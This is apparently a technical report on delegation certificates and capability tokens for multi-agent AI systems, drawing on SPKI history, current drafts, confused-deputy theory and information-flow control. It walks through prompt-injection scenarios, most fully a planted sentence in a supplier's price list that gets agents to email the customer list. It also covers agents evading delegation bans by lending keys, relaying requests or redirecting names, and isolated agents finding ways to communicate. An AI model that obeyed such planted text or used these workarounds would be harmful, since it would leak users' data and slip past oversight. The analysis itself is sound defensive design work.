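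The Decentralized Identity Foundation (DIF), an industry group, is also working on delegation for agents. *Delegated Authority Evaluations v1.0 Preview* (Zagidulin and Caballero, 2026) assesses how explicit, loggable and enforceable delegation is in current systems. The working group has agreed on the text, but the foundation's steering committee has not yet approved it. The foundation's *Trusted AI Agents* page lists software that adds delegation to MCP.

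Actual use lags well behind. Prakash cites a 2025 scan by the security company Knostic, which found that none of about 2,000 MCP servers required authentication. The MCP specification supports OAuth but makes it optional. Niyikiza works for Tenuo and Asor for Attenu, and each company has written software for its employee's draft. Hassan describes the software for the third draft as a proof of concept that no organization has adopted.

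In *Delegation technologies*, a February message to a mailing list on capabilities, Karp (2026) included SPKI with macaroons and UCAN among the candidates for a DIF report on delegation. But Niyikiza, Asor, and Suresh and Gao chose JWTs, Prakash chose JWTs and Biscuit, and Hassan left the format open. None of them mentions a deployed agent system that uses SPKI certificates, and Prakash's survey of eleven kinds of earlier work omits SPKI.

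## Whether a certificate can forbid or limit further delegation

An SPKI certificate has only a yes-or-no flag for whether its holder may delegate further. SPKI's designers began with a number that limited how long a delegation chain could grow, but later gave it up. Some of them wanted no limit at all, because a key holder who isn't allowed to delegate can share access in other ways. The same disagreement has now arisen over AI agents. The tokens that Niyikiza and Asor propose contain a number that limits the chain's length.

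### The three options SPKI considered

Ellison and colleagues describe three camps on how to control delegation. One wanted no control, so that every holder could delegate. Its members argued that a ban would fail because a holder could still lend out its private key or run a service that signs requests for others. They added that a ban might also encourage careless handling of keys.

Another camp wanted the flag because some issuers need to forbid delegation. Their example was the US Commerce Department, which could give a key the right to declare encryption software exportable and to pass that right on to manufacturers. The department would presumably want a legal agreement with each manufacturer, so it wouldn't let one manufacturer pass the right to another.

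The remaining camp wanted a number that limits how many times holders can pass a permission on, to keep it from spreading too far.

The group chose the flag, although they granted that the argument for no control was logical. They assumed that people value their private keys too much to lend them, or that hardware would keep the keys from being copied. Neither would prevent a holder from running a signing service, though the group thought a lack of network connectivity might. That safeguard doesn't apply to AI agents, which are always connected at least to their harness.

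SPKI's designers had two objections to a numeric limit on delegation depth. Nobody can predict the right depth, since a holder may always need one more level, for example to give a laptop a temporary key. A depth limit also doesn't restrict how many delegates each holder creates.

### Depth and width

Suppose a permission may travel three levels below the orchestrator and every agent starts ten sub-agents. There are 10 sub-agents on the first level, 100 on the second and 1,000 on the third, or 1,110 in all. With b sub-agents per agent and d levels, the total is b + b² + … + b^d:

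| Sub-agents started by each agent | 1 level | 2 levels | 3 levels | 4 levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 14 | 30 |
| 10 | 10 | 110 | 1,110 | 11,110 |
| 100 | 100 | 10,100 | 1,010,100 | 101,010,100 |

A limit of three levels prevents a chain of four sub-agents, each started by the one before, but it doesn't restrict how many sub-agents each agent can start. If every agent starts a hundred, the third level alone will have a million. Even with a limit of one level, the orchestrator can have any number of direct sub-agents.

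A verifier can check depth because it receives the whole chain, but it can't check width because the chain doesn't show what other certificates the same agents signed. A quota written into the certificate wouldn't help by itself, since an orchestrator with a quota of ten could sign an eleventh certificate and a verifier that examines one chain at a time would find nothing wrong with it. Enforcing a quota requires a count across chains, so Asor leaves any limit on width to the infrastructure that issues the tokens. A harness can keep that count because it starts every sub-agent. Claude Code's default limit of 20 sub-agents at once is a control of this kind, although it doesn't limit the total.

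None of these sub-agents can have more permission than the orchestrator, but each is another session that might obey a planted instruction. If each independently had a one-in-a-thousand chance of obeying, the chance that at least one did would be 0.3 percent for three sub-agents and 67 percent for 1,110. The real figures would differ because sub-agents that run the same model on similar files aren't independent, but the risk depends much more on the number of agents than on the length of any one chain.

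### The argument that a ban makes matters worse

Bucci, Caballero and colleagues, in *Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, a draft for the Decentralized Identity Foundation edited by Alan Karp, revive the case for no control. They call limits such as a ban on further delegation an "anti-pattern", a common remedy that does more harm than good. Karp, in *Blocking Delegation is an Anti-pattern*, names SPKI's flag as an example. The argument has four steps:

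1. A holder who may not delegate can still share access, by lending its key or by relaying requests.
2. Holders will do this when the ban keeps them from finishing their work.
3. Lending and relaying are worse than delegating, because they hide who acted, and a borrowed key usually gives the borrower more access than it needs.
4. The owner is therefore less secure with the ban than without it.

SPKI's no-control camp had already made the first point and suspected that a ban might backfire. Bucci and Karp also explain why it would.

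In Karp's example, a user is allowed to query and update a database but has reached the depth limit on delegation. They want to run a query with a program they don't fully trust. Because they can't sign a certificate that covers only queries, they are tempted to give the program their own credential, which would also let it change the data in their name. The reader in the running example could face the same problem. If its delegation flag is off, it can't sign a certificate that lets a charting program open just one spreadsheet. If the program runs with the reader's key instead, it can open the whole sales folder.

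Bucci and colleagues distinguish this from delegation and call it impersonation. They compare it to telling a friend your personal entry code for a nightclub. The club can't tell which of you came in, and you can't shut your friend out without changing your own code.

The argument was developed for people and conventional software. For AI agents, much depends on where the keys are.

### When the harness holds the keys

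SPKI's designers hoped that hardware would prevent people from copying their keys. A harness can similarly prevent a model from sharing an agent's key, because the model never holds it. The harness identifies which agent wrote a tool call and signs the request with that agent's key.

A sub-agent has copies of its parents' certificates, because they are part of its own chain. In June 2026, Neil Madden asked on the OAuth mailing list what would stop an agent from reusing a parent's token in Niki Niyikiza's design. Niyikiza replied that the agent would also need the parent's private key. The protocol assumes that agents don't share keys with those they delegate to, and it leaves key storage to whoever deploys it.

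The harness must also not give the reader a tool that signs arbitrary text. Otherwise, a helper could write a file request, have the reader get it signed, and present it as the reader's own. The harness can prevent this by signing only requests that it is about to send itself.

In a less careful setup, the key might be in a file or setting that the agent's shell tool can read. An attacker could then plant a sentence in a spreadsheet telling the reader to copy the key into its summary. Bucci and colleagues doubt that a language model can protect a secret from a clever enough version of the prompt "Tell me your private key". Anyone who steals the key can sign calls with it, so requiring a signature on every call would not stop them.

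Bucci and colleagues also warn that a shared secret usually grants more than one permission. That is true of a person's password, but a harness can create a new key for each sub-agent and give it a single narrow certificate. Whoever obtained the reader sub-agent's key could use it only to read the sales folder for an hour.

Karp proposes a similar arrangement in the foundation's draft, called an Agent Policy Enforcer. This ordinary, non-AI program keeps all secrets away from the agent and uses them on the agent's behalf. In the most extreme version, the agent can communicate with other agents and services only through the enforcer, which can block dangerous requests. Such a program would make a ban on delegation much harder to evade, so Karp's objection to bans is weakest in systems that use one.

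But the developer of the harness can still let agents share keys. If the reader's delegation flag is off and the developer wants the reader to have helpers, the easiest option is to sign the helpers' calls with the reader's key. Claude Code already does something similar when a sub-agent shares the orchestrator's connection to an outside service. With a shared key, the verifier can't tell the agents apart, and each helper has all the reader's permissions. The ban then backfires as Karp predicts, because of the developer's decision rather than a model's.

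### Relaying requests in messages

Keeping keys in the harness doesn't prevent relaying. A helper without file access can ask the reader for the first-quarter sales figures, and the reader can open the file and reply. The verifier receives a properly signed request from an agent that has permission to make it. To prevent this, the harness would have to cut the reader off from other agents, but the reader exists to send them summaries. Agents that cooperate this way have more authority than their separate permissions suggest.

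Relaying is still less dangerous than lending a key. The reader's model receives each request and may refuse it. Each exchange takes at least one more model call, and relaying ends when the reader's session does. A borrowed key works at full speed without the lender's involvement and keeps working after the lender has stopped.

Bucci and colleagues are right that relaying makes the verifier's log less useful, since it would name only the reader. But if all the agents run in one harness, an investigator could find the helper's question in the harness's message records. That takes more work than checking a signature, and the messages may not show who was responsible for the call. If the agents belong to different companies, neither company may have the full conversation. Howell and Kotz's quoting would let the reader mark a request as coming from the helper, but the verifier would have to trust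 the reader to do so.

It is less certain that agents would resort to lending or relaying. Karp observes that most people want to follow a policy unless it prevents them from doing their jobs. Bucci and colleagues expect more problems from agents, which have broken rules to finish their tasks. But they don't measure how often agents that can't delegate lend or relay instead. An agent that isn't allowed to start helpers can often do the work itself, only more slowly. It has more reason to lend or relay if the work requires a tool that only another agent has.

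### Asking holders not to delegate

Karp recommends a request such as "Please do not delegate" instead of a ban. A holder may override it by giving a reason, and the owner can use the log of exceptions to improve the policy. Bucci and colleagues describe a similar experimental system, Voluntary Oblivious Compliance, which warned employees when a delegation violated company policy but let them go ahead if they justified it. An SPKI issuer could do something similar by turning the delegation flag on and putting the request in the certificate's comment, which the verifier ignores.

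This approach suits people better than AI agents. It relies on most holders complying, but Bucci and colleagues warn that agents interpret instructions loosely, especially those that restrict them. They conclude that strong limits shouldn't depend on an AI's interpretation. An orchestrator under an attacker's influence could also invent a plausible reason for an exception. The log would still help the user find mistakes afterwards, and the harness could hold each exception until the user approves it, though that amounts to a ban with an approval step.

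On a World Wide Web Consortium mailing list in April 2026, Daniel Hardman suggested a firmer control. In KERI, a system for managing keys, a delegator can require its own countersignature before a delegate passes a permission on. Karp (2026) replied that the delegate can always share its credential, and recommended the "caretaker" pattern, which dates from the 1970s. In this pattern, the delegator gives out access to a program it controls, which forwards only approved requests to the real resource. The user could give the orchestrator access to such a program instead of to the file server. The program would check every request, including relayed ones, and the user could shut it off at any time. The drawback is that this requires an additional server, which must be running whenever the agents need a file.

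### Names as a way round the flag

SPKI's local names provide another way around a ban on delegation, because whoever defines a name can redirect a permission granted to it, even if the delegation flag is off. Ellison and colleagues consider this useful for managing keys. A person can keep a long-lived key in a safe place, use it to define a name, and point the name at a working key that they replace regularly. If the permission were granted directly to the long-lived key with the flag off, they couldn't pass it to the working key.

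An orchestrator could use names to do much more than replace one key. SPKI lets people define groups by giving several keys the same name, so the orchestrator could define "reader" as a thousand keys at once. It could also define "reader" as a name that belongs to another agent's key, and that agent could then choose who gets access.

A name definition has validity dates but no tag or delegation flag, so every key behind the name receives the whole permission. The orchestrator can shorten the period but can't narrow the permission. When a certificate forbids further delegation, the orchestrator can still share access to all of /data/ through a name, but it can't sign a certificate for just the sales folder. This is a particularly clear example of Karp's complaint about bans. Unlike a borrowed key, a redirected name leaves evidence, because the requester has to present the definition that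 the orchestrator signed.

A verifier can close the loophole by accepting only keys as subjects, as in the running example.

### Why the depth number came back

Niyikiza's drafts weren't based on the debate over SPKI. When Madden recommended SPKI in the June exchange, Niyikiza agreed that it overlapped with the drafts and promised to read the SPKI specification properly.

The depth limit is partly meant to prevent attackers from overloading verifiers with extremely long chains. A single cap in the verifier is enough for that, and Niyikiza requires one in addition to the number in each token.

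The other purpose of a depth limit is to limit trust. Every delegation adds an agent that may choose badly without breaking any rule. Suppose the user allows email to ten colleagues. An agent in the middle of the chain, acting on a planted instruction, could narrow the permission to the one colleague the attacker wants to reach, and the verifier would accept this as proper attenuation. A depth limit restricts how many agents in one chain can make such choices, but not how many chains there are.

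The maximum depth also lets the user make a choice that SPKI leaves to the orchestrator. Suppose the user wants the orchestrator to create sub-agents that can't delegate further. In SPKI, the user has to turn on the orchestrator's delegation flag, and the orchestrator then decides whether to turn on the flag for each sub-agent. A careless orchestrator might turn it on for all of them. With Niyikiza's tokens, the server can set the maximum depth to 1 on the user's behalf, and no agent can raise it, which helps when the orchestrator's judgement is in doubt.

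Within one harness, the depth of delegation is also easier to predict than SPKI's designers feared. The harness creates the keys, so no agent needs an extra level of delegation for a temporary key, and products such as Claude Code already limit how deeply sub-agents may nest. Depth is still hard to predict across companies. In another of Karp's examples, a maximum depth of 3 works for everyone until one company adds a security step that requires another delegation, and that company's delegation chains stop working.

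The June version of the draft accepts much of this criticism. Niyikiza advises issuers to leave room for subprocesses, handoffs between agents and key changes, and warns that a limit set too low encourages holders to reuse broader tokens. Nobody can raise the limit within an existing chain. To raise it, the server has to issue a new first token, and the agents have to derive all the others again.

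Niyikiza's and Asor's drafts both limit delegation with a field called `del_max_depth`, but they count depth differently. In Niyikiza's design, a maximum of 5 allows five delegations after the first token. Asor, who suggests a low maximum such as 5, counts all the tokens in the chain, including the first, so the same setting allows only four delegations. If every agent starts ten sub-agents, a maximum of 5 allows 111,110 sub-agents under Niyikiza's rule and 11,110 under Asor's. Asor wants the designs to converge, which will require a single meaning for the field.

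### Separate tokens for delegating and for using tools

SPKI's designers also considered letting a holder delegate a permission without being able to use it. They decided this restriction would achieve nothing, because the holder could create a second key pair, grant the permission to the new key and use it with that key. In SPKI, anyone who may delegate a permission may therefore also use it.

In the March version of the draft, Niyikiza tried to separate permission to delegate from permission to call tools. The holder of a delegation token could derive further tokens, but verifiers refused any tool call made with it. An execution token allowed tool calls, and its holder could also derive further tokens within the depth limit. Whenever a token of one type was derived from a token of the other, the two tokens had to name different keys.

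Niyikiza argued that agents need this separation more than earlier capability systems did. In those systems, it was often harmless for a holder to grant itself a permission, because the software was trusted and the parties stayed the same. AI agents may read hostile text, and they act without a person confirming each step. In the running example, the orchestrator could have a delegation token for files and email, which it can only pass on, and an execution token for searching and payments. If it followed a planted instruction to email an unfinished report, the verifier would refuse a call made with the delegation token.

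But SPKI's objection applies here too. The verifier checks only that the two keys differ, so an orchestrator that can generate keys can derive an execution token for a second key of its own. It can even get both types of token for the same key, because the rule compares each token only with its direct parent:

1. The orchestrator has a delegation token for its key, O.
2. It generates another key, P, and derives a delegation token for it. Both tokens have the same type, so the rule doesn't apply.
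3. It uses P to derive an execution token for O. The type changes and the two keys differ, so the verifier accepts the token.

The orchestrator can now delegate the permission and use it with the same key. The detour takes two levels of delegation, so a maximum depth of 1 would prevent it. However, the orchestrator could still derive an execution token directly for a second key.

The separation works only if the harness controls the keys. A harness could generate every key itself and derive execution tokens only for sub-agents it has just started. The orchestrator then couldn't grant itself permission to send email, but it could still start a mailer and tell it what to send. The mailer hasn't read the file with the planted instruction, so it might notice something is wrong, or it might just send the email.

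Niyikiza dropped the two types in June. The current version only advises whoever deploys the system to use different keys for agents that plan and agents that call tools, since verifiers can't tell from a token which role an agent has. In the reply to Madden, Niyikiza said the design deliberately lets an orchestrator still call tools itself after deriving narrower tokens for its sub-agents.

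## What a sub-agent can do through other agents

A certificate chain limits which tool calls a verifier accepts from a sub-agent's key, but not what other agents do with the sub-agent's output. The reader in the running example can't send email, but it writes text for an orchestrator that can have email sent. A planted instruction can therefore reach the orchestrator through the reader's text and cause an email to be sent without violating any certificate.

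### Permission and authority

Miller and Shapiro's *Paradigm Regained* distinguishes permission, which covers direct access, from authority, which also covers effects caused through other programs. In the paper's example, Bob has no permission to read a computer's password file, but he has the authority to read it because Alice has permission and sends him copies of the text. *Permission and Authority Revisited* (Drossopoulou, Noble and colleagues, 2016) later proposed formal definitions of both terms.

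"Permission" and "authority" are easy to confuse, and *Permity* (Nicol, 2026) proposed replacing them. In the mailing-list discussion that followed, Alan Karp gave the example of a web server. Only the server and its administrator have permission to read the home page file, yet any visitor can see its contents because the server sends them out. Karp added that a program's authority changes if the programs it calls start to behave differently, even if its permissions stay the same. If the user switches the orchestrator to a more compliant model, every sub-agent may gain authority even though nobody has signed a new certificate.

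Miller and Shapiro describe a way to set an upper limit on authority by following the routes that messages can take. Let P(x) be the permissions of agent x. The tool calls that agent a can bring about then lie within

P(a) ∪ P(b1) ∪ P(b2) ∪ …

where b1, b2 and so on are all the agents that a's output can reach, directly or through others. The reader's output reaches the orchestrator and, through it, the mailer. The union contains all four of the user's permissions, whereas the reduction rule gives the reader only the sales folder.

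This limit is cautious because it assumes every agent along the route might do whatever it is asked. Miller and Shapiro get tighter limits by accounting for how the programs on the route behave. That works well for a short program whose code someone can check, but nobody can guarantee how a language model will respond to a hostile summary. The user's own certificates still limit what tool calls the whole group can make.

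### A leak that passes every check

Suppose that reports@example.com forwards to a mailing list that includes a supplier's staff. The supplier has planted a sentence in a price list, asking any AI system that reads it to append the full contents of customers.csv to its summary. Both files are in /data/sales/, and all the certificates are valid when the agents act:

| Step | What the verifier checks | Result |
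|---|---|---|
| The reader opens the price list | the reader's chain covers /data/sales/ | allowed |
| The reader opens customers.csv | the same chain covers this file too | allowed |
| The reader returns a summary with the customer list in it | nothing, because this is a message and not a tool call | no check |
| The orchestrator copies the list into the report and starts the mailer | nothing yet; the mailer's new certificate is within the orchestrator's own permissions | no check |
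| The mailer sends the report to reports@example.com | the mailer's chain covers this address, and its tag leaves the body open | allowed |

At each check, the signatures are valid, the keys match from link to link, and every delegator had the right to delegate. The supplier still receives the customer list, and the reader has caused an email that it had no permission to send.

A stricter email tag wouldn't help much. The user could fix the body of the email in advance, but then the mailer could send only text written before the agents started work. The limit on the recipient does help, since without it whoever planted the sentence could have had the list sent to any address.

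### Hardy's compiler

Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* describes an incident in the 1970s at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run, collected statistics in a file called STAT. To let the compiler write to STAT, Tymshare's staff allowed it to write to any file in its home directory, which also contained the company's billing records, BILL.

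A compiler let users name a file to receive debugging output. One user entered BILL, the name of the file that held the billing records. The user had no permission to write to that file, but the compiler did, so the operating system opened it at the compiler's request and the compiler overwrote the records.

Hardy attributes the problem to the compiler having permissions from two sources, Tymshare for the statistics and the user for the debugging output, with no way to indicate which to use. The engineers added a system call for switching between the two sets of permissions, but some applications soon needed more than two sets.

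### The agent as a deputy

An agent has even more trouble telling its masters apart, because the user's request, the orchestrator's message and the contents of every file reach the model as text. Surapani and colleagues describe prompt injection, planting instructions in material that a model will read, as a way to bypass authorization. The agent has permission to read the file but not to follow instructions in it. They conclude that the severity of an attack depends on the authority available at that moment, however crude the planted text is. They also cite work by Lee and colleagues on "prompt infection", in which an instruction copies itself from agent to agent like a computer worm, even though the agents authenticate each other correctly throughout.

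In the leak above, the reader is in the same position as Hardy's compiler. The planted sentence named customers.csv, and the reader opened the file with its own permission. In *Confused deputy*, a July discussion among capability designers, Karp (2026) defines a confused deputy as one that uses its permissions on a resource somebody else has designated. The user chose the address the mailer used, so by this definition only the reader was a confused deputy, although the damage happened when the mailer sent the email.

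### Naming a resource and proving permission in one act

Capabilities address Hardy's problem by making naming a resource and proving permission to use it a single act. The user would have to give the compiler a capability for the output file instead of the text "BILL". A user without permission to write to BILL would have no such capability to give. The compiler would hold a separate capability for STAT and use it only for statistics.

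Miller, Yee and Shapiro (2003), in *Capability Myths Demolished*, call this property "no designation without authority" and find that SPKI lacks it. SPKI improves on access lists by making the requester choose and present a certificate. But the certificate names the resource in plain text, and anyone can copy that name into a message without having permission to use the resource. Miller, Yee and Shapiro think developers could still use SPKI to build deputies that can't be confused, if each certificate arrived with the request it was meant for and the deputy kept track of which certificate belonged to which request. SPKI has no secure way to bind a certificate to such a request, so developers would have to add one.

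Suppose the mailer can attach files and has its own permission to read /data/. The reader, which may read only the sales folder, asks it to attach /data/payroll/may.csv. The mailer can open the file, so this is Hardy's case again. The developer would apply the remedy by taking away the mailer's file permission and requiring a certificate with every attachment request. The reader could supply one for a sales file but not for the payroll file.

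This arrangement conflicts with a ban on delegation. If the reader's delegation flag is off, it can't sign a certificate giving the mailer access to a file, even one the reader itself may read. It can only paste the file's contents into a message, which no verifier checks.

### Attacks that capabilities don't stop

Surapani and colleagues write that confused deputies can't arise in a system where programs can act only through capabilities given to them. Rajani, Garg and Rezk proved in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* that capabilities prevent only some confused deputy attacks. They consider a program safe if, for each resource the attacker wants to change, either the attacker can't influence what the program writes there or the attacker could have written the same thing directly.

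Capabilities prevent attacks in which the attacker supplies the name of the resource, as in Hardy's case. They don't prevent attacks in which the deputy properly holds the capability and the attacker influences how it is used:

- The attacker supplies the value. A deputy copies text from a place where the attacker can write to one where the attacker can't. The mailer does this when it sends the reader's text.
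- The attacker influences a decision. In Rajani and colleagues' example, the deputy writes either 41 or 42 depending on a setting that the attacker controls. An agent does something similar when a sentence in a file persuades it to send a report now instead of waiting for approval.

They also proved that capabilities are enough if trusted code never holds a capability for anything the attacker wants to change. They say this restriction makes a programming language useless for almost all practical purposes. It would rule out the mailer, whose job is to hold the email permission and send text it receives from others.

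Agents have another weakness, which William Leslie described in the July discussion without mentioning AI. A deputy that puts its capabilities in a table and lets the client choose one is open to confusion again. A language model with a list of tools works much like this, since text from many sources influences which tool it picks. Mark Miller replied to Leslie that a deputy is safe from the attack if it designates resources only by capabilities, but that many normal deputies don't meet this severe condition.

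Miller and colleagues advise a deputy to label each capability with its purpose on receiving it. If the labels exist only in the model's context, planted text can contradict them, but the harness can store them outside the model. For example, it could refuse to use the email certificate except in the step that sends the finished report. This limits when the mailer can send, but the finished report may still contain the customer list.

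### Certificates that cover several resources

One certificate can cover several files or tools. If a request names one of them outside the certificate, the name is again separate from the proof of permission. Bucci and colleagues therefore require the holder to first issue itself a certificate for only the resource it wants to use, and to present that certificate with the request.

Karp, who edits their draft, had long given this advice but by June 2026 was struggling to defend it. *Certificate capabilities* (Karp 2026) uses the example of a certificate that allows its holder to read foo.txt and bar.txt. The holder can reissue it for foo.txt alone, or present the original and write "foo.txt" in the request. The verifier refuses access to any file the certificate doesn't cover, so naming the file in the request gives no more access than reissuing the certificate. Reissuing also requires an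 extra signature and adds a link for the verifier to check.

Matt Rice thought the danger lay in sharing such certificates. He compared them to a father's workshop, where it is easier to hand over the existing list of all the tools, including the dangerous ones, than to write a new certificate for one screwdriver. Kevin Reid questioned whether "one resource" has a fixed meaning, since the owner of a database can offer a cell, a row or a query as a single object. He thought the real design mistake would be to give holders no way to narrow a certificate.

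Karp defended bundles as convenient. A certificate for "*.mp3" covers songs that don't exist yet, so a user can share a whole music collection as it grows. Rice thought this made bundles worse, because nobody can tell when signing the certificate what it will cover. The user's grant for /data/ also covers files that don't exist yet.

After a meeting on June 19, Karp reported that using the bundle directly has one real disadvantage, because it shows the service receiving the request what else the holder may do. In August, *Designating the resource with certificate capabilities* (Karp, 2026) added a rare case in which names are ambiguous. Bob has a certificate from one person to query a database and a certificate from another person to update it. He calls a service that needs the query permission for one argument and the update permission for the other, but both certificates use the same name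 for the database. If the software matches the certificates to the wrong arguments, the call fails. Identifying each certificate by its hash avoids the problem.

For AI agents, Rice's point matters more than Karp's. Suppose the orchestrator has a single token for all four tools. When it searches the web, the verifier checks the call against the token and allows only the search, so reissuing would add no protection. But when the orchestrator starts the reader, it is easiest to pass on everything in the token, just as the main products already pass on all tools by default. With four separate certificates, passing on one takes no more effort than passing on all of them.

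The loss of privacy is more serious for agents than for most software, because a dishonest search company that received the whole token could see the orchestrator's other permissions and return search results containing instructions tailored to those permissions. Separate certificates also prevent this.

Many sub-agents also couldn't reissue a certificate before each use. The reader can't sign a certificate for its own key while its delegation flag is off. In Niyikiza's design, each reissue uses up one level of depth, so a mailer at the maximum depth couldn't reissue one either. Issuing narrow certificates in the first place is simpler.

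### Tracking where data came from

Surapani and colleagues say a verifier needs both a record of who passed permissions to whom and a separate record of where information came from and where it may go. A certificate chain contains only the first. Rajani and colleagues proved that a program can prevent every confused deputy attack in their model by also keeping the second. The program labels each value with the sources that influenced it, including any that did so through the program's decisions, and does not write the value to a protected place if the attacker is one of them.

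CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, applies this idea to language models. *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes how it works:

1. A planning model receives only the user's request and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes the tool calls.
3. A second model, which has no tools, extracts information from untrusted text when the program asks for it.
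4. The interpreter labels every value with its sources and with the people who may read it.
5. Before each tool call, a policy examines the arguments and their labels and allows or refuses the call.

CaMeL could stop the customer leak in two ways. The planning model never reads the price list, so the planted sentence can't add a step that opens customers.csv. If the program opened that file for another reason, the customer data would carry a label naming who may read it, and a suitable policy would block emailing it to anyone else. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stops nearly all the attacks in the AgentDojo benchmark with comparable task performance.

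The labels must be correct, and someone must write the policies. If the planned program branches on a value from an untrusted file, the file's author can influence which of the planned steps run. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) notes that Python makes it hard to prove in advance where information can flow, and recommends a simpler language with bounded loops and explicit conditions.

When several agents work together, their messages must also include the labels. If the reader sends the orchestrator plain text, the orchestrator can't tell which sentence came from the supplier. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) extends CaMeL's approach to multi-agent systems, where an instruction planted in one agent's database can spread to others. The software that delivers messages within one harness can carry the labels, but an agent that receives a message from another company has to trust the sender's labels.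 *DelegateGuard* (2026) enforces permissions and information flow together for delegated work.

Tracking is hardest inside the model. Conventional tools follow data as a program copies it, but a model can paraphrase a secret or act on it without repeating it. *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai and Wen, 2026) also covers information that an agent stores in memory and uses in a later session. On the paper's benchmark of 400 scenarios, its system traced such flows substantially better than Fides, an earlier system that labels data for secrecy and trustworthiness. But it works offline, so it can help an investigator explain the leak only after the email has been sent.

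A cautious system can instead treat everything in a model's context as having influenced everything it writes. If the reader opens both the price list and customers.csv, its whole summary is labelled untrusted and confidential. The orchestrator takes on the same labels when it reads the summary, and the policy may block even a harmless report. Researchers call this label creep. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) identifies two ways to reduce it: separating the agents' contexts better and removing labels under controlled conditions. The study examines how the number of agents, their arrangement and their tools affect the severity of label creep, because administrators can change all of these.

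### Typed messages and separate readers

The harness can also restrict what the reader may return. Instead of free text, it could require a form such as:

```
{"q1_total": 412000, "q2_total": 398500, "files_read": 6}
```

Ordinary software checks that each field contains a whole number within a set range, so neither the supplier's sentence nor the customer list can pass through this form. The range matters because a number field without a limit could hold a credit card number. A total between 0 and 10 million can carry about 23 bits, which is less than four letters of plain text. An agent could still leak a longer secret by filling in the form many times, so the harness should also limit the number of submissions.

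The planted sentence could still make the reader report a false total, which is a small-scale version of Rajani and colleagues' value attack. The form also doesn't suit every task. It works for adding up sales, but an orchestrator that has to find out why customers are complaining needs a field for sentences, and that field can carry instructions.

*APPA* (2026) combines typed messages with labels. When an agent needs to read something untrusted, it starts a temporary copy of itself, which takes on the labels of whatever it reads. The copy can return its result only in a fixed format, and the original agent carries on without those labels. This avoids dividing the work among permanent agents in advance. If a check fails, the agent receives a list of possible remedies instead of just a refusal.

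Certificates are most useful for keeping untrusted input away from confidential data. The orchestrator could start one reader for files from suppliers and another for internal files, each with a certificate for its own folder. If the price list contained an instruction to open customers.csv and the first reader tried to follow it, the verifier would refuse. The first reader could still ask the orchestrator to get the file from the second, so its replies should be typed as well. Somebody also has to sort the files correctly, because even an internal spreadsheet may contain comments that a customer wrote.

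The separation fails if the agents have another way to communicate. In a July 2026 incident, AI agents that were supposed to be isolated communicated with one another. Agents can communicate through shared folders, which the harness can find from the certificates. It intersects the paths one sub-agent may write with the paths another may read. If the result isn't empty, the first can leave messages for the second.

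## Spending limits, revocation and combinations of permitted acts

Some limits depend on what has already happened. A verifier can check a 40-dollar payment against a certificate, but it needs a record of earlier payments to enforce a 100-dollar total. A certificate's tag and dates also don't show whether the user has changed their mind since signing, or whether an agent requesting to post to the web has just read a secret file.

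### Why a certificate can't count

A certificate's text is fixed when it is signed, so it can't keep a running balance. If someone changed a 100-dollar limit to 60 after a 40-dollar payment, the signature would no longer match, and the holder could still present the original. Kortesniemi (2015), in *Access Control in Distributed Systems using SPKI Authorisation Certificates*, concludes that limiting use requires a separate mechanism to track it. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) includes spending budgets among the constraints an issuer can encode as data in a signed token, but someone still has to add up the payments made against that budget.

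Suppose the user lets the orchestrator spend 100 dollars, using the payment tag from the running example, and the orchestrator delegates the shopping to five buyers. It signs a certificate for each buyer that allows payments from 0 to 100 dollars. That range is identical to the user's, so intersecting the two leaves it unchanged, and all five chains are valid. If each buyer pays 100 dollars, the user spends 500.

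A tag describes a set of single acts, so it can't express "at most 100 dollars in total", which is a condition on a series of payments. A series can exceed that limit even though each payment is in the user's set. This is consistent with the proof that a chain can't widen a permission.

A buyer can overspend with a single certificate, because a certificate that can be used for five payments of 100 dollars can also be used for many more. If the certificate lasts an hour and the payment service accepts one such payment per second, the buyer can spend 360,000 dollars.

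Agent tokens have the same gap. In Prakash's protocol, the budget is a ceiling for each token, and the verifier doesn't track total spending. The agent records its cost afterwards, but only for auditing. Suresh and Gao's AgentCap checks a delegated token's call limit against its parent's but not its siblings', so a parent with ten calls could give ten to each of five children. The gateway tracks how many calls remain, but it can limit the total only if it subtracts all the children's calls from one shared count.

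### Splitting, counting and one-use certificates

The orchestrator could split the money in advance and give each buyer 20 dollars. The harness has to enforce the split, since the orchestrator could otherwise sign a sixth certificate. *Token Budgets* (2026), which catalogues 63 incidents of agents overrunning their budgets, demonstrates one method in the programming language Rust. A program can split a budget or merge two budgets but can't copy one, and the compiler rejects code that tries to spend the same budget twice. But any code allowed to create a budget can still create too much money.

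Splitting the budget equally can leave money with buyers that don't need it. If the five buyers get 20 dollars each but need 35, 10, 10, 10 and 10, the total needed is only 75, yet the first buyer can't finish until other buyers return some money. Spending from each share must also be tracked, or a buyer could make many 20-dollar payments. If each buyer uses a different shop, each shop can track that buyer's spending without contacting the others.

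A shared counter avoids this waste. The verifier keeps one balance for the certificate the user issued to the orchestrator and deducts every payment whose chain includes that certificate, so all five buyers draw on the same 100 dollars. The verifier must check the balance and deduct the payment in a single step. Otherwise, two 60-dollar payments that arrive together could both pass.

In a 2000 conference paper, *A Revocation, Validation and Authentication Protocol for SPKI Based Delegation Systems*, Kortesniemi, Hasu and Sars proposed adding such quotas to SPKI. Their examples included five bus trips and 1,000 dollars a month on a credit card. They acknowledged that quotas add overhead, require the verifier to store data, and need an online connection.

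In the version that Kortesniemi later described, a quota server first reserves the amount and then commits it, which matters when a chain contains several limits. Suppose the user limits the orchestrator to 100 dollars in total and the orchestrator limits a buyer to 20. If the verifier deducted a payment from one quota and the payment was then refused under the other, the first quota would be reduced for a payment that never happened. The server also requires the buyer's signed request, so a dishonest shop can't use up the quota by itself.

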